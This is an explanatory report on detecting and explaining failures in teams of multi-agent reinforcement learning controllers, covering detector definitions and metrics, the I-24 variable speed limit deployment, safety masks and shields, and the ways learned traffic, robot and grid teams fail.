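# Interpretable Failure Detection in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Traffic, Robotics and Energy Grids

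## Teams of learning agents and what counts as detecting a failure

In multi-agent reinforcement learning (MARL), several controllers, called agents, learn by trial and error to act together in one environment. They may be traffic signals along a road, robots in a warehouse or batteries on a power network. After training, each agent follows a rule that no person wrote, and the team's performance depends on how well these rules fit each other. Failure detection aims to identify, before or during operation, that such a team is going wrong. It is interpretable when it gives an operator more than an alarm, with evidence to inspect about which agent was involved, when, and how the problem spread.

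### One learning agent

At each time step, an agent controlling a single traffic signal receives an observation, such as the queue lengths from its road sensors, and picks an action, either keeping the current green or switching. The training program then returns a reward, a number such as the negative of the number of waiting cars. The policy is the learned rule, usually a neural network, that turns observations into actions.

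The immediate reward is a poor guide because a switch loses time now and brings its benefit later. Training therefore aims to maximize the return, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, a sum of current and future rewards in which the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, gives later rewards less weight. The return isn't known until the run is over, so many methods also train a critic, a function that estimates it in advance. A critic can estimate V(h), the expected return after a history h of observations and actions, or Q(h, a), the expected return from taking action a after that history and following the policy from then on.

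Amato (2024), in *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, explains how the policy and critic improve each other in actor-critic training. After each step the algorithm computes an error, δ = r + γV(h′) − V(h), where r is the reward, V is the critic's estimate, and h′ is the history one step later. Suppose the critic estimated −100, the step brought a reward of −12, the new estimate is −80, and γ is 1. Then δ is +8, which means the result was better than the critic's estimate, so the algorithm makes that action more likely and raises the estimate. Q-learning, the main alternative, needs no separate policy because the agent takes the action with the highest Q-value. Some failure detectors use these Q-values and others use action probabilities, so the training method limits which detectors an operator can use.

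### The formal model of a team

Now put three signals, A, B and C, on one road. The standard model for such a team is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process (Dec-POMDP). Its parts, in Amato's definition, are these:

- The agents are the three signals.
- The state s is the full truth about the road: every vehicle's position and speed, and the colour of every light.
- Each agent has its own set of actions. With two choices per signal, the team has 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 joint actions.
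- The transition function T(s, **a**, s′) gives the probability that joint action **a** turns state s into state s′.
- Each agent receives its own observation, here the queues at its own junction, with a probability that depends on the new state and the joint action.
- The reward R(s, **a**) is one number for the whole team, here minus the number of cars waiting anywhere on the road.

The last part of the model is a horizon (the number of steps) or a discount factor. Signal B cannot detect a queue at C until the queue backs up into B's sensors, so B does better when it acts on its whole history rather than only its latest reading. Amato warns that policies using only the latest observation can be arbitrarily worse than policies with memory.

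If the shared reward drops from −20 to −60, all three traffic signals receive the same −60, whichever of them caused the jam. Researchers call this the credit assignment problem. It makes training harder, and it means an operator who watches only the team reward can see that something is wrong but not where.

It is also impractical to check a team by going through every possible policy. Suppose each sensor reports one of ten queue levels and the signals make three decisions in a row. By Amato's counting formula, each signal then has 2¹¹¹ possible policies and the team has 2³³³, roughly 10¹⁰⁰. Training instead produces policies that do well in the situations that happened to be sampled.

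### Training together, acting apart

Amato sorts training methods into three regimes. Under fully centralised control, one program sees everything and chooses every action, which needs fast, reliable communication and scales badly. Under fully decentralised learning, each agent learns alone and treats the others as part of the environment. Under centralised training with decentralised execution, the three signals learn in a simulator where the algorithm sees all the queues, but on the street each signal acts on its own sensors. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Intelligent Transportation Systems* (2025), a survey of transport applications, calls this third regime the dominant model in current research. Amato agrees that it is the most popular, but not that it is always the best. Under mild assumptions, methods with centralised critics match decentralised ones in theory, and in experiments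 they often perform about the same.

A centralised critic is normally used only in training, and the agents can run without it. A detector that relies on the critic must therefore keep it running after training or apply it later to recorded data. In live use, the critic also needs data from every agent, which requires the communication that decentralised execution was meant to avoid.

Methods also differ in how many critics they use and what those critics take as input. The table compares four common methods: independent Q-learning, multi-agent deep deterministic policy gradient (MADDPG), counterfactual multi-agent policy gradients (COMA) and multi-agent proximal policy optimisation (MAPPO).

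| Method | Value estimates | Input | Separate estimate for each agent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent Q-learning | One function per agent | The agent's own history and action | Yes |
| MADDPG, original form | One critic per agent | Information from all agents, and all their actions | Yes |
| COMA | One shared critic | Information from all agents, and all their actions | No |
| MAPPO, standard form | One shared critic | The state or all agents' histories, without actions | No |

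Two kinds of question depend on these columns. The first is whether the agents expect the same future. *Testing for Coordination Failures in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Gross, Betten and Spieker, 2026) points out that under standard MAPPO, disagreement between agents' estimates is always zero because there is only one estimate. The second is how a small change in A's action would alter C's prospects, which requires a critic that takes A's action as an input. Shefin, Gupta and colleagues need such a critic in *Interpretable Failure Analysis in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Systems* (2026). Where the training algorithm does not supply one, they fit a "probe critic" to recorded runs and use it only for analysis.

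With parameter sharing, all agents use one set of network weights, but their estimates can still differ if each agent feeds in its own observations. *Benchmarking Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Cooperative Tasks* (Papoudakis, Schäfer and colleagues, 2020) describes parameter sharing as a common configuration. Gross and colleagues call this arrangement "centralised" training, and their comparison of estimates works there.

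Value estimates can also be misleading. Value decomposition methods, such as value decomposition networks (VDN), train one function per agent so that the functions add up to a team value. Amato notes that each function's output can then be arbitrary and need not estimate any return, so a difference between two agents' outputs need not mean that they expect different returns. He also shows that when agents observe only part of the environment, a critic that is given the true state but not the agents' histories can be badly wrong, which makes a detector built on it wrong as well.

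### Detecting, predicting, attributing, explaining

Suppose traffic on the three-signal road locks up at 8:10.

Detecting a failure means raising an alarm once it has begun. *Decentralized Anomaly Detection in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Kazari, Shereen and Dán, 2023) defines a detector as a function that takes one agent's observations and another agent's actions up to the present and returns 0 for normal or 1 for abnormal.

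Predicting the failure means raising the alarm at 8:00, while traffic still flows and someone can act. Gross and colleagues do a form of this before deployment by judging from the starting position alone whether a test run is likely to go badly.

Attribution means identifying the agent and the step that caused a failure, for example that signal B switched too early at 8:07. The earliest alarm is not enough to identify them, because a problem can spread from one agent to another and be detected first at an agent that did nothing wrong.

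An explanation gives the cause of the failure and how it spread. For example, B switched early and sent a platoon of cars into C's red light, and the queue at C then blocked A.

A method may do one of these well and not attempt the others. Shefin and colleagues do not compare their results on finding the first failing agent with those of any other method. Their stated reason is that earlier detectors, including Kazari and colleagues', flag abnormal behaviour without identifying where it started.

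### What the papers count as a failure

The word "failure" itself changes meaning from paper to paper.

Gross and colleagues count a run as a failure if its total reward falls below a threshold. They set the threshold two standard deviations below the policy's own average or, when they compare testing methods, at the 5th percentile of its rewards under random testing. Both thresholds are relative to the policy under test, so under the percentile rule about one random run in twenty counts as a failure however good or bad the policy is. The paper acknowledges that the rule also cannot distinguish a coordination failure, in which the agents' choices clash, from incompetence by one agent.

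Kazari and colleagues look for abnormal behaviour, meaning actions that other agents would not have predicted. In their experiments, a run counts as abnormal only if an attacker controls or deceives one agent, so a run that the team loses through its own mistakes counts as normal.

Shefin and colleagues define failure as an agent entering a non-robust state, where a small change in what it observes would cause a large change in its policy. They flag an agent when its instability rises well above its range in fault-free runs, even if nothing has visibly gone wrong.

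Operators mostly care about physical accidents, such as a collision, a blocked junction or a voltage outside its limits. The first three definitions capture these only indirectly. Gross and colleagues use reward as a proxy for collisions, because their environments penalise collisions, and say that a user could substitute an explicit accident criterion. However, a reward threshold can miss an accident if the team gains enough reward elsewhere to offset the penalty.

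The same event can be a failure under one of these definitions but not another. If an attacker holds signal B on green for five extra seconds when the road is empty, B has departed from its normal behaviour but the return barely changes. If traffic leaving a stadium jams the road while all three signals follow their learned policies, the return collapses even though no agent has departed from its normal behaviour. A detector that catches 95 per cent of failures under one definition may catch few under another, so the papers' headline figures cannot be used to rank their methods.

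### Scoring a detector

Most detectors produce a score and raise an alarm when it crosses a threshold. The true positive rate is the share of abnormal runs that trigger an alarm, and the false-alarm rate (or false positive rate) is the share of normal runs that do. A stricter threshold lowers both. Plotting the true positive rate against the false-alarm rate across all thresholds gives the receiver operating characteristic curve, and the area under it, the AUC, summarizes the detector's performance in one number.

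The AUC is also the probability that a randomly chosen abnormal run scores as more abnormal than a randomly chosen normal one. If two abnormal runs score 0.9 and 0.4, and three normal runs score 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, then five of the six possible pairs are in the right order, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

A detector with a high AUC can still be useless to an operator, because AUC does not account for how rare failures are. If one run in a thousand is abnormal, a detector that catches every failure at a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent raises about ten false alarms for each real one. Experiments also usually count false alarms per run of fixed length, but a traffic signal runs all day, and its operator would want to know the number per week.

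Detection delay is the time from the start of the trouble to the alarm. Kazari and colleagues average it over attacked runs, and count a missed attack as if the alarm had come at the end of the run. In a 25-step game, a missed attack therefore counts as a delay of at most 25 steps, so the average means little without the detection rate. The delay also needs converting into real time, because ten steps are 50 seconds for a traffic signal that decides every five seconds, and two and a half hours for a battery that decides every fifteen minutes.

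The usual measure of attribution is accuracy, the share of runs in which the method identifies the right agent. Random guessing would be right one third of the time with three agents and one fifth of the time with five. Measuring accuracy requires knowing the right answer, so Shefin and colleagues attack a chosen agent themselves and check whether the method finds it.

### The recurring test environments

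Three simulated games appear again and again in this work.

Simple Spread is one of the Multi-Agent Particle Environments, a family of two-dimensional navigation tasks. Agents must cover a set of landmarks without bumping into each other. The shared reward falls as the distance from each landmark to its nearest agent grows, and collisions bring a further penalty.

*The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge* (Samvelyan, Rashid and colleagues, 2019) introduced SMAC, a set of small battles in the video game StarCraft II. A separate agent controls each unit on one side and sees only the area around that unit, while the game's built-in program controls the enemy units.

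In Level-Based Foraging, agents move around a grid and collect food. Each agent and food item has a level, and a group can pick up an item only if its members' levels add up to at least the item's level, so agents must cooperate to collect some items.

Ellis, Cook and colleagues (2022) found deficiencies in SMAC as a test and built a successor, *SMACv2*, with procedurally generated scenarios, so that agents face situations in evaluation that they never met in training. Kazari and colleagues and Shefin and colleagues both used the original SMAC. Their detectors learn what normal play looks like from earlier runs, which is probably easier when the battles resemble each other than on a road where the traffic changes from day to day.

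## Why traffic, robot and grid operators try multi-agent learning, and how far it is deployed

The main technical reason for trying multi-agent learning on roads, in warehouses and on power networks is that each agent has far fewer actions to choose from than a single policy controlling the whole network. Ten junctions with four signal phases each (a phase is a set of movements that get green together) have 4¹⁰, or 1,048,576, joint choices at every step, and an eleventh junction raises this to 4.2 million. A single policy has to learn how good all of these are, and engineers must retrain it when the city adds a junction. If every junction has its own agent, each agent picks among only four phases.

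A central controller also depends on its links. *Reinforcement Learning Based Oscillation Dampening* (Jang, Lichtlé and colleagues, 2024) describes a test in November 2022 in which 100 cars on Interstate 24 near Nashville, Tennessee, took target speeds from one server. The server went offline for about ten minutes on the Wednesday, and on the Thursday it responded slowly or not at all because one of its queries had grown to the point where it needed too much computation. Even when the server worked, its traffic data were about three minutes old. An agent that needs only its own sensors can keep working through such an outage.

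Engineers often design conventional controllers from equations for the system, but good equations for a road full of human drivers are hard to get. Reinforcement learning can do without them because the agents learn by trial and error. In practice, though, they train in a simulator, which is itself a model of the road, so its errors can carry over into the policy. A trained policy takes little computation to run, which *Adaptive Traffic Signal Control based on Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives as an advantage over adaptive signal systems that solve an optimisation problem in real time.

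### The case for central or conventional control

A junction mostly affects its neighbours, so a central program can break the problem into parts without listing all million joint choices.

Conventional methods also have a longer record on real roads. *Real-World Deployment and Assessment of a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning-Based Variable Speed Limit* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reviews earlier systems that adjust speed limits to traffic, and most of those deployed follow hand-written rules. One exception is SPECIALIST, a controller based on traffic shock wave theory. On 14 km of the A12 motorway in the Netherlands, it resolved nearly 80 per cent of shock waves when active.

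During the 100-car week on I-24, the organisers tested controllers built from mathematical models alongside learned ones, as *Control of multi-agent systems* (2023) describes. *Traffic smoothing using explicit local controllers* (2023) presents evidence that a single car with a model-based controller dissipated a stop-and-go wave during the Wednesday rush hour.

Operators also have to explain what their controllers do. The traffic management centre for I-24 required posted limits to stay close to actual traffic speeds so that staff could explain them to motorists, even though this ruled out some unconventional ways of breaking up traffic waves. Having one controller make every decision also avoids the need to work out which agent failed first.

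### Traffic signals

The agents, observations, actions and rewards are the same as in the three-signal road, but real signal controllers are more constrained. A standard American controller arranges up to eight phases in two parallel rings, with barriers that both rings must cross together, so conflicting movements never get a green light at the same time.

Most research has left such details out. *Adaptive Traffic Signal Control based on Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* criticises earlier studies for limiting the number of phases and fixing their order and duration. It tests its agents in a simulation of a real corridor with realistic timing and compares them with the coordinated signal plans in use there.

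*Evaluating the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning based Adaptive Traffic Signal Control* (2026) uses the full eight-phase signal structure. At one simulated intersection, the learned controller cut average delay by 11 to 32 per cent, depending on the traffic movement, compared with an optimised version of the vehicle-actuated control that cities use now. This is a fair baseline, but a study of one intersection cannot test coordination between intersections.

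*Systematic Analyses of Reinforcement Learning Controllers in Signalized Urban Corridors* (2026) identifies two obstacles to practical use. Controllers must handle traffic demand they were not trained on, and they should not need training from scratch for each new road network. The paper's early experiments suggest that agents with shared parameters can produce a green wave, in which a platoon of vehicles meets successive green lights, without direct coordination between junctions. All of this work treats field use as a future step.

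### Speed limits on Interstate 24

The strongest real-world case is a MARL policy that has set the variable speed limits on 17 miles of the I-24 highway since 8 March 2024. It was still running when Zhang and colleagues published their evaluation in 2025, and they describe it as the first field deployment of MARL for this task.

Each of the 67 overhead signs is an agent. Every 30 seconds it receives the traffic speed and occupancy (how much of the time vehicles cover a sensor) from its own sensor and from its upstream neighbour's, together with the limit that the next sign downstream has just chosen. It then picks 30, 40, 50, 60 or 70 mph. One term of its reward function penalises a high limit in congestion, another rewards a smooth step-down in speed before a queue, and a third rewards high limits when traffic allows. The terms encourage neighbours to cooperate, but each sign maximises its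 own reward, unlike the agents in the shared-reward Dec-POMDP of the previous section.

Each of the 34 westbound speed limit signs has five possible actions, so a single controller for all of them would have to choose among 5³⁴ joint actions, about 6 × 10²³. Zhang and colleagues avoided this by using MAPPO to train one policy that all the signs share. They trained it on eight simulated signs along seven miles of road, tested it on 34 simulated signs, and then ran it on all 67 real ones. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues also measured the mismatch between simulated and real traffic data, and they reported that the policy was robust to it (*Field Deployment of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Based Variable Speed Limit Controllers*, 2024).

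On I-24, one software system collects the sensor data, works through the signs in order from the most downstream one, and sends the speed limits to the traffic management centre. The agents therefore do not act separately, as they would in the textbook setup. The deployment is good evidence that multi-agent training scales, but it does not show whether the agents could cope if their links failed. The central system also makes monitoring easier, because every observation and action already passes through it.

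The system made about 34 million decisions in its first six months. CPS-VO's *AI-Driven Speed Control System Marks One Year of Safer Roads on I-24* reports 70 million decisions and 55 million trips in the first year. The decision totals sound larger than they are because they count each sign once every 30 seconds, including every step at night when the sign just shows its maximum.

Zhang and colleagues compared the learned policy with the rule-based algorithm previously used on I-24. They assessed the quality of warnings over 15 weekday mornings in June 2024, on a stretch where 276 cameras track individual vehicles. When traffic ahead was slower than 30 mph, the learned policy had posted 30 mph in 88.6 per cent of cases, and the old algorithm would have done so in 74.4 per cent. False warnings were about equally rare, at 1.6 and 1.7 per cent. The old algorithm only ran in the background during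 this comparison, so its results come from traffic that the learned policy was controlling.

In the same experiment, the researchers also scored the learned policy with the roadside radar data that it used as input. Its success rate was 98.0 per cent by this measure, but more than nine points lower when they scored it with camera data. A monitor that reads the same sensors as the controller can miss the same slow traffic.

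To measure response times, they labelled 546 unexpected slowdowns by hand from January to June 2024. The learned policy reacted in under a minute on average, compared with 2.15 minutes for the old algorithm. When the management centre recorded an event, it did so more than nine minutes after the start. Some staff now treat a lowered speed limit at an odd time or place as an incident alarm and check nearby cameras.

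The crash figures are much weaker. The abstract of the 2025 paper gives a 26 per cent fall in the crash rate. The underlying table compares the year before variable limits began, in June 2023, with the year after:

| Crashes per month | Year before | Year after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| System active (limit below the maximum) | 18.4 | 15.8 | −14% |
| System inactive | 23.6 | 26.5 | +12% |
| Sum of the two | 42.0 | 42.3 | +1% |

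The 26 per cent figure seems to come from adding the 14 per cent fall to the 12 per cent rise. The total number of crashes barely changed, although traffic grew by 6.6 per cent, so crashes per vehicle fell by perhaps 5 or 6 per cent. To estimate when the system would have been active the year before, the researchers ran old sensor data through the algorithm. If that estimate was off, some of the earlier crashes may have been counted in the wrong row. The MARL policy ran for only about three and a half of the twelve months after the launch, and the rule-based algorithm ran for the rest. Zhang and colleagues call the crash results preliminary.

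The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Deploying an Artificial Intelligence-based Decision Support System (AI-DSS) with Variable Speed Limits* (2026) reports a 14 per cent reduction in crashes, based on a year and a half of data. The reduction is hard to attribute to the learned policy because the same project also added ramp extensions, emergency pull-offs, lane control signs and upgraded signals, according to the department's *Evaluating the Impacts of I-24 Smart Corridor Strategies* (2026). The findings of faster reactions and better warnings are more reliable because the researchers compared two algorithms on the same road to get them.

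### One hundred cars on the same road

The November 2022 test used single-agent training, although it is often mentioned alongside the speed limits because it used the same highway and also put many learned controllers on the road at once. Jang and colleagues used ordinary proximal policy optimisation to train one simulated car, followed by a line of simulated human drivers, and then copied the trained controller onto a fleet of Nissan Rogues. The cars did not communicate with each other. The researchers' article reports multi-agent training only in a simulation of another highway, where controlling one vehicle in ten cut average fuel consumption by 25 per cent.

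Each car observed its own speed, whether a vehicle was close ahead, and the server's target speed. It acted by changing the speed and gap settings of its factory-fitted adaptive cruise control. The reward penalised fuel use by the car and those behind it, hard acceleration, and departures from the target speed. The learned controller ran on more than 80 cars on the Wednesday and Thursday and on 100 on the Friday.

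Jang and colleagues could not measure fuel savings directly because nobody knows how traffic would have moved on those mornings without the controlled cars. Instead, they compared vehicles close behind a controlled car with vehicles further back, and found less variation in speed and lower fuel consumption among the closer vehicles. This suggests that the controlled cars smoothed traffic but doesn't prove it, because they also drove more slowly to open up gaps, which would lower speeds right behind them even without smoothing.

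### Robot fleets and power grids

In a warehouse, each robot is a natural choice of agent. It observes its position, its current order and nearby robots, then moves to a neighbouring floor cell or waits. The team gains reward for each delivery and loses some for each collision or delay.

The case for learning is weaker here than on a road. The operator has an exact map, controls every robot and can install good wireless coverage. A central planner can reserve each cell for one robot at a time, which prevents collisions between robots as long as they all follow the plan. Learning is more useful where people share the floor, or where the fleet is too large for the planner to compute routes in time.

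Power grids have at least two tasks suited to multi-agent learning. One is voltage control, where the agents are devices such as solar inverters and batteries on a local network. Each agent observes the voltage and power at its own connection and decides how much reactive power to supply or absorb. Reactive power flows back and forth without doing useful work, but it raises or lowers the voltage. The reward falls when a voltage leaves its permitted range. Companies that run local networks often have few sensors and imperfect records of their cables, so the lack of an accurate model gives them some reason to try learning.

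In topology control, the agents are substations. They observe how heavily each line is loaded and change which lines connect to each other to steer power away from an overload. The reward stays high while every line is within its limit. A substation with two busbars and six connections has 2⁵ = 32 possible arrangements, so ten such substations have about 10¹⁵ combined arrangements. However, the operator of a high-voltage grid normally has a good model of it and can calculate the effect of a proposed switch before making it. This favours a design in which the learned policy only proposes switches and a conventional calculation determines whether they are made.

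The results from I-24 do not transfer to warehouses or power grids, because a driver who sees a wrong speed limit can still brake, but no person checks a faulty inverter command before it affects the network. It is also hard to judge from research papers how much warehouse firms and grid companies use learned control, since they have little reason to publish this information.

### Masks, shields and fallback controllers

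An action mask removes forbidden actions before the agent chooses. On I-24, federal guidance allows a drop of at most 10 mph from one sign to the next as drivers approach slow traffic. If the downstream sign is set to 40 mph, the mask removes 60 and 70 from the options for the next sign upstream. The reward already discouraged such jumps, but Zhang and colleagues added the mask because a reward can only make a violation unlikely.

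A shield lets the policy choose and then replaces a bad choice. I-24 has three corrections of this kind, which the researchers call safety guards:

- Speed matching deals with extreme choices. If the policy picks 30 mph while traffic moves at 43 and the downstream sign shows 50, the sign posts 50.
- A cap keeps each sign at or below the legal maximum for its stretch of road.
- A smoothing rule removes isolated peaks, so that 30, 60, 50 becomes 30, 50, 50.

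The management centre's own software checks the limits again before posting them. New versions are also tested on live data for about a month before they control any signs.

Zhang and colleagues report that the policy runs without correction up to 98 per cent of the time. This figure excludes signs with a lower legal maximum, which the training had not allowed for. With those included, it is 81 per cent westbound and 87 per cent eastbound. The figure is also an average that includes quiet hours; in the eastbound peak, the guards changed about one decision in seven even at signs with the normal maximum. Masked choices are counted as the policy's own, so the figure does not show how often the policy would have broken the 10 mph rule without the mask.

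An operator who sees only the posted limits could therefore miss a policy that is getting worse, because the mask and the guards would hide its errors. Logging the raw choice next to the final one would avoid this, and a rising correction rate would be a simple warning sign. The guards also enforce only the rules someone wrote down. In the June 2024 comparison, even with every guard in place, the policy missed 11.4 per cent of the warnings it should have given.

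Jang and colleagues describe a safety shield for an earlier version of their controller that set the car's acceleration directly. The shield forces the car to brake if the gap to the vehicle ahead falls below 6 × [v(1 + 4/30) + 1 − u] metres, where v is the car's speed and u is the speed of the vehicle ahead, both in metres per second. When both vehicles travel at 30 m/s, the minimum gap is 6 × 5 = 30 metres. The formula deliberately overstates the car's own speed, because otherwise the minimum gap would be zero whenever the two speeds matched. The training reward also penalised the policy for triggering the shield, so that it would not learn to rely on it.

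For the 100-car test, the team relied on the factory cruise control and its standard safety functions, kept that cruise control as the fallback, and limited the speed setting to between 20 and 73 mph. On the Wednesday, the main fleet used the learned controller only when heading west and switched back to the factory cruise control elsewhere.

A fallback controller only helps if the system reliably detects when to use it, and early versions of this switch did not. The first version decided that a car was heading west if its latitude had not fallen since the last reading, so in stationary traffic a little GPS noise could give the wrong answer. A later version misread some eastbound locations as westbound. The final version matched the car's position to a map of the road and took a vote over the last ten comparisons.

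### Is MARL "increasingly deployed"?

Shefin and colleagues open their paper with the statement that MARL "is increasingly deployed in safety-critical domains", and they name robot fleets, transport, communication networks and power grids. Their own experiments use Simple Spread and StarCraft II. The traffic examples sort as follows:

| Example | Training | Furthest stage reached |
|---|---|---|
| I-24 speed limits (Zhang and colleagues) | Multi-agent | Routine operation from March 2024 |
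| 100 cars on I-24 (Jang and colleagues) | Single-agent | Field trial, one week in November 2022 |
| Signals on a corridor (*Adaptive Traffic Signal Control based on Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*) | Multi-agent | Simulation |
| Signals at one junction (*Evaluating the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning based Adaptive Traffic Signal Control*) | Single-agent | Simulation |

Multi-agent learning is in daily use on one highway. That is enough to call it deployed on highways, but showing that deployment is increasing would take a count over several years. Zhang and colleagues reviewed earlier work on learned speed limits and found that none of it had been used on a real road.

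Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues (2026) write in *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* that autonomous AI systems are "increasingly proposed" for critical engineering domains, and they point to a gap between benchmark tests and the requirements of real operations. Their survey mostly covers agents built on large language models, so it bears on MARL only indirectly, but most of the traffic work is also better described as "proposed" than "deployed".

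### Legal duties in the European Union

The EU AI Act treats an AI system as high-risk if its maker intends it as a safety component in managing road traffic or supplying electricity. The Act's preamble describes such components as systems that directly protect infrastructure or people but are not needed for the infrastructure to function. A learned monitor that detects dangerous grid states would probably fit this description, but it is less clear whether a policy that only controls traffic signals would.

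A high-risk system must record events automatically throughout its life, so that people can identify risky situations and monitor how it operates. Its design must let a human overseer understand its limits, notice anomalies, override its output and stop it. Organisations that use the system must generally keep the logs they control for at least six months. For a team of agents, a useful log would need to include each agent's observations and actions as well as the team's reward.

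These duties do not apply yet. The EU has postponed the rules for high-risk systems, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026). They will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses listed in the Act, including road traffic and electricity supply, and from 2 August 2028 to AI inside products that other EU safety laws already cover.

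## How a team of learned policies fails

A team of learned policies can fail because the agents' choices do not fit together, even when every agent works as trained. It can also fail because a sensor, actuator or link breaks, or because conditions differ from those in training. Sometimes the reward left out something that people care about, and sometimes an attacker controls an agent. The cause limits which detectors can help. For example, a detector that looks for an agent behaving oddly will find nothing if all the agents are following their policies.

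### Coordination failure among intact agents

Gross and colleagues define a coordination failure as one caused by incompatible choices among the agents, even though each agent picks the best action by its own value estimates. In a hypothetical example, two solar inverters share a power line whose voltage has dropped to 0.94 times its nominal level, below the allowed range of 0.95 to 1.05. Either inverter can correct this alone by supplying reactive power, which raises the voltage by 0.06 to 1.00. If both do so, the voltage reaches 1.06, which is too high. It would then be enough for one of them to stop, but if both stop, the voltage falls back to 0.94 and the cycle starts again.

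Joint training should teach the inverters to share the work, but only in situations they encountered often enough. They also act on local observations, so neither can tell what the other is about to do. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), a general classification of failures among AI agents, lists unequal information as one way agents with the same goal can miscoordinate.

Gross and colleagues ran trained, undisturbed teams from 25,000 random starting states in each game. Up to 5.6 per cent of runs earned a reward more than two standard deviations below the team's average. If rewards followed a bell curve, 2.3 per cent of runs would fall that low, so much of this could be ordinary variation.

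Their counts of visible clashes are better evidence. In Simple Spread, two separately trained agents collided in 47.6 per cent of the failing runs (roughly the worst twentieth by reward) and in 21.7 per cent of the others. When the agents shared one network, the figures were 22.1 and 15.9 per cent.

The researchers also counted errors in a game where a speaker knows the right landmark and a listener must move to it. The listener ended up nearest a wrong landmark in about 99 per cent of failing runs, but also in about 64 per cent of the other runs. The standard game has three landmarks, so a listener that ignored every message would be wrong about two thirds of the time. These pairs seem to have barely learned to communicate, so they are a poor guide to how a well-coordinated team fails.

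### Faults in sensors, actuators and links

A dead lane sensor may report zero vehicles, just as a working sensor does for an empty lane. The policy then has no input that favors a green light for that lane, so the queue grows while the reading stays at zero. Patchy coverage can have the same effect. *HALight* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of roadside antennas for electronic toll collection, which cover some lanes better than others.

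When traffic detectors miss vehicles, the share they miss can matter more than how many lanes are affected. *Stability-Preserving Reinforcement Learning for Heterogeneity-Aware Composite Max-Pressure Traffic Signal Control* (2026) simulated this with a conventional max-pressure controller, which compares the queues on either side of each junction. With 30 per cent of lanes affected, the controller did much worse as the detectors missed more vehicles. Changing the share of affected lanes made much less difference when the miss rate stayed at 30 per cent.

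A likely reason is that the controller depends on which queue is longest. Suppose two queues hold 20 and 12 cars. If both sensors miss 30 per cent of the cars, the readings are 14 and 8.4, and the longer queue still gets the green light. If only the first sensor is faulty and misses half the cars, the readings are 10 and 12, and the shorter queue gets the green light. The paper's own controller also uses data from connected vehicles, and it was much less sensitive to missed detections.

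An actuator fault prevents an agent from carrying out its action as chosen. *Fault Tolerant Multi-Agent Learning with Adversarial Budget Constraints* (2025) explains that this can hurt the whole team because most successful training methods assume that every agent reliably carries out its actions, and teammates learn to count on that. Shi, Pei and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Fault Tolerance in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, call learned teams "highly vulnerable to unexpected faults".

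*Wolfpack Adversarial Attack for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect of random malfunctions in StarCraft II by replacing actions of randomly chosen agents at random moments. A standard team's average win rate over six scenarios fell from 98.7 to 78.6 per cent.

By contrast, *Multiagent Reinforcement Learning in Enhancing Resilience of Microgrids under Extreme Weather Events* (2026) reports only a slight decline in performance when some agents failed in a power-grid simulation. The agents controlled batteries on a local network with 33 connection points. One battery can partly substitute for another, whereas the agent at one junction cannot change a stuck traffic light at the next. The network was also an easy case because power had only one path to each point. According to the paper, coordination is much harder to learn on meshed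 networks, where power can take several paths.

Lost messages may do less harm than wrong readings. *Communication-Enhanced Tutoring for Efficient Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that its agents still learned well with up to 60 per cent of the links between pairs of agents down, although the researchers had not adapted the learning method to such disruptions. An agent that receives no message can still act on its own observations, but it will act on a wrong reading if it cannot detect the error. Links matter more where agents use them to fill gaps in their own data. In Hu and colleagues' proposed system, each signal uses information from neighbouring junctions when some of its lane readings are missing, so losing a link would remove some of that information.

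Passing one robustness test is weak evidence that a team will pass another. *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Mao and colleagues, 2025) reports 82,620 experiments on robot hands, quadrotor swarms, traffic signals and voltage control. All four environments are simulators based on real robots or data, although the paper calls them "real-world". The researchers disturbed observations or actions, either slightly for all agents or twice as strongly for one agent. A team that coped with disturbed actions across all agents could still fail when a single agent had noisy observations.

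In 9 of the 18 tasks, training settings such as the learning rate influenced the results more than the choice of algorithm did. Sharing one set of network weights among the agents sometimes made teams less robust, perhaps because an input that misleads one agent then misleads them all. The speed limit signs on Interstate 24 also share a policy, but Li and colleagues did not test that system.

### Conditions and teammates unlike those in training

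A policy that does well on average can do badly in a traffic pattern that was rare in its training. *A Distributionally Robust Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning Framework for Intelligent Intersection Control* (2026) tested teams of traffic-signal policies on a simulated grid of 25 junctions and a model of Monaco. On the grid, performance dropped sharply when heavy traffic ran from west to east, because it created a bottleneck at the central junction. In Monaco, the policies did poorly under a different demand pattern, which the paper attributes to the network's asymmetric layout. The traffic patterns that a team handles badly therefore depend on the road network, and a list of them compiled in one city may not apply in another.

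Varied training helps a controller handle unfamiliar demand. At the single junction in *Evaluating the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning based Adaptive Traffic Signal Control*, a controller trained on several demand patterns outperformed conventional signal control even when the new demand was very different. Incidents are harder to cover because a crash changes the road as well as the demand. It closes a lane, and a longer green light no longer clears the queue. *Robustness of Reinforcement Learning-Based Traffic Signal Control under Incidents* (2025) argues that controllers need testing against such events because much of the research relies on controlled experiments that leave them out.

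Teammates are also part of each agent's environment. If signal B learned to send cars on just as C turns green, its policy works well only while C keeps that timing. If C's controller fails and C switches to a fixed timetable, the fallback may be safe at C, but B was not trained with a neighbour that runs on one. An operator who retrains only one agent takes a similar risk.

### A reward that leaves out a safety requirement

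If a traffic signal's reward counts only waiting cars, the signal earns no reward for letting pedestrians cross and can score well while they wait for minutes or run across on red. A monitor that tracks the same reward will not detect this failure, because the reward leaves out pedestrians.

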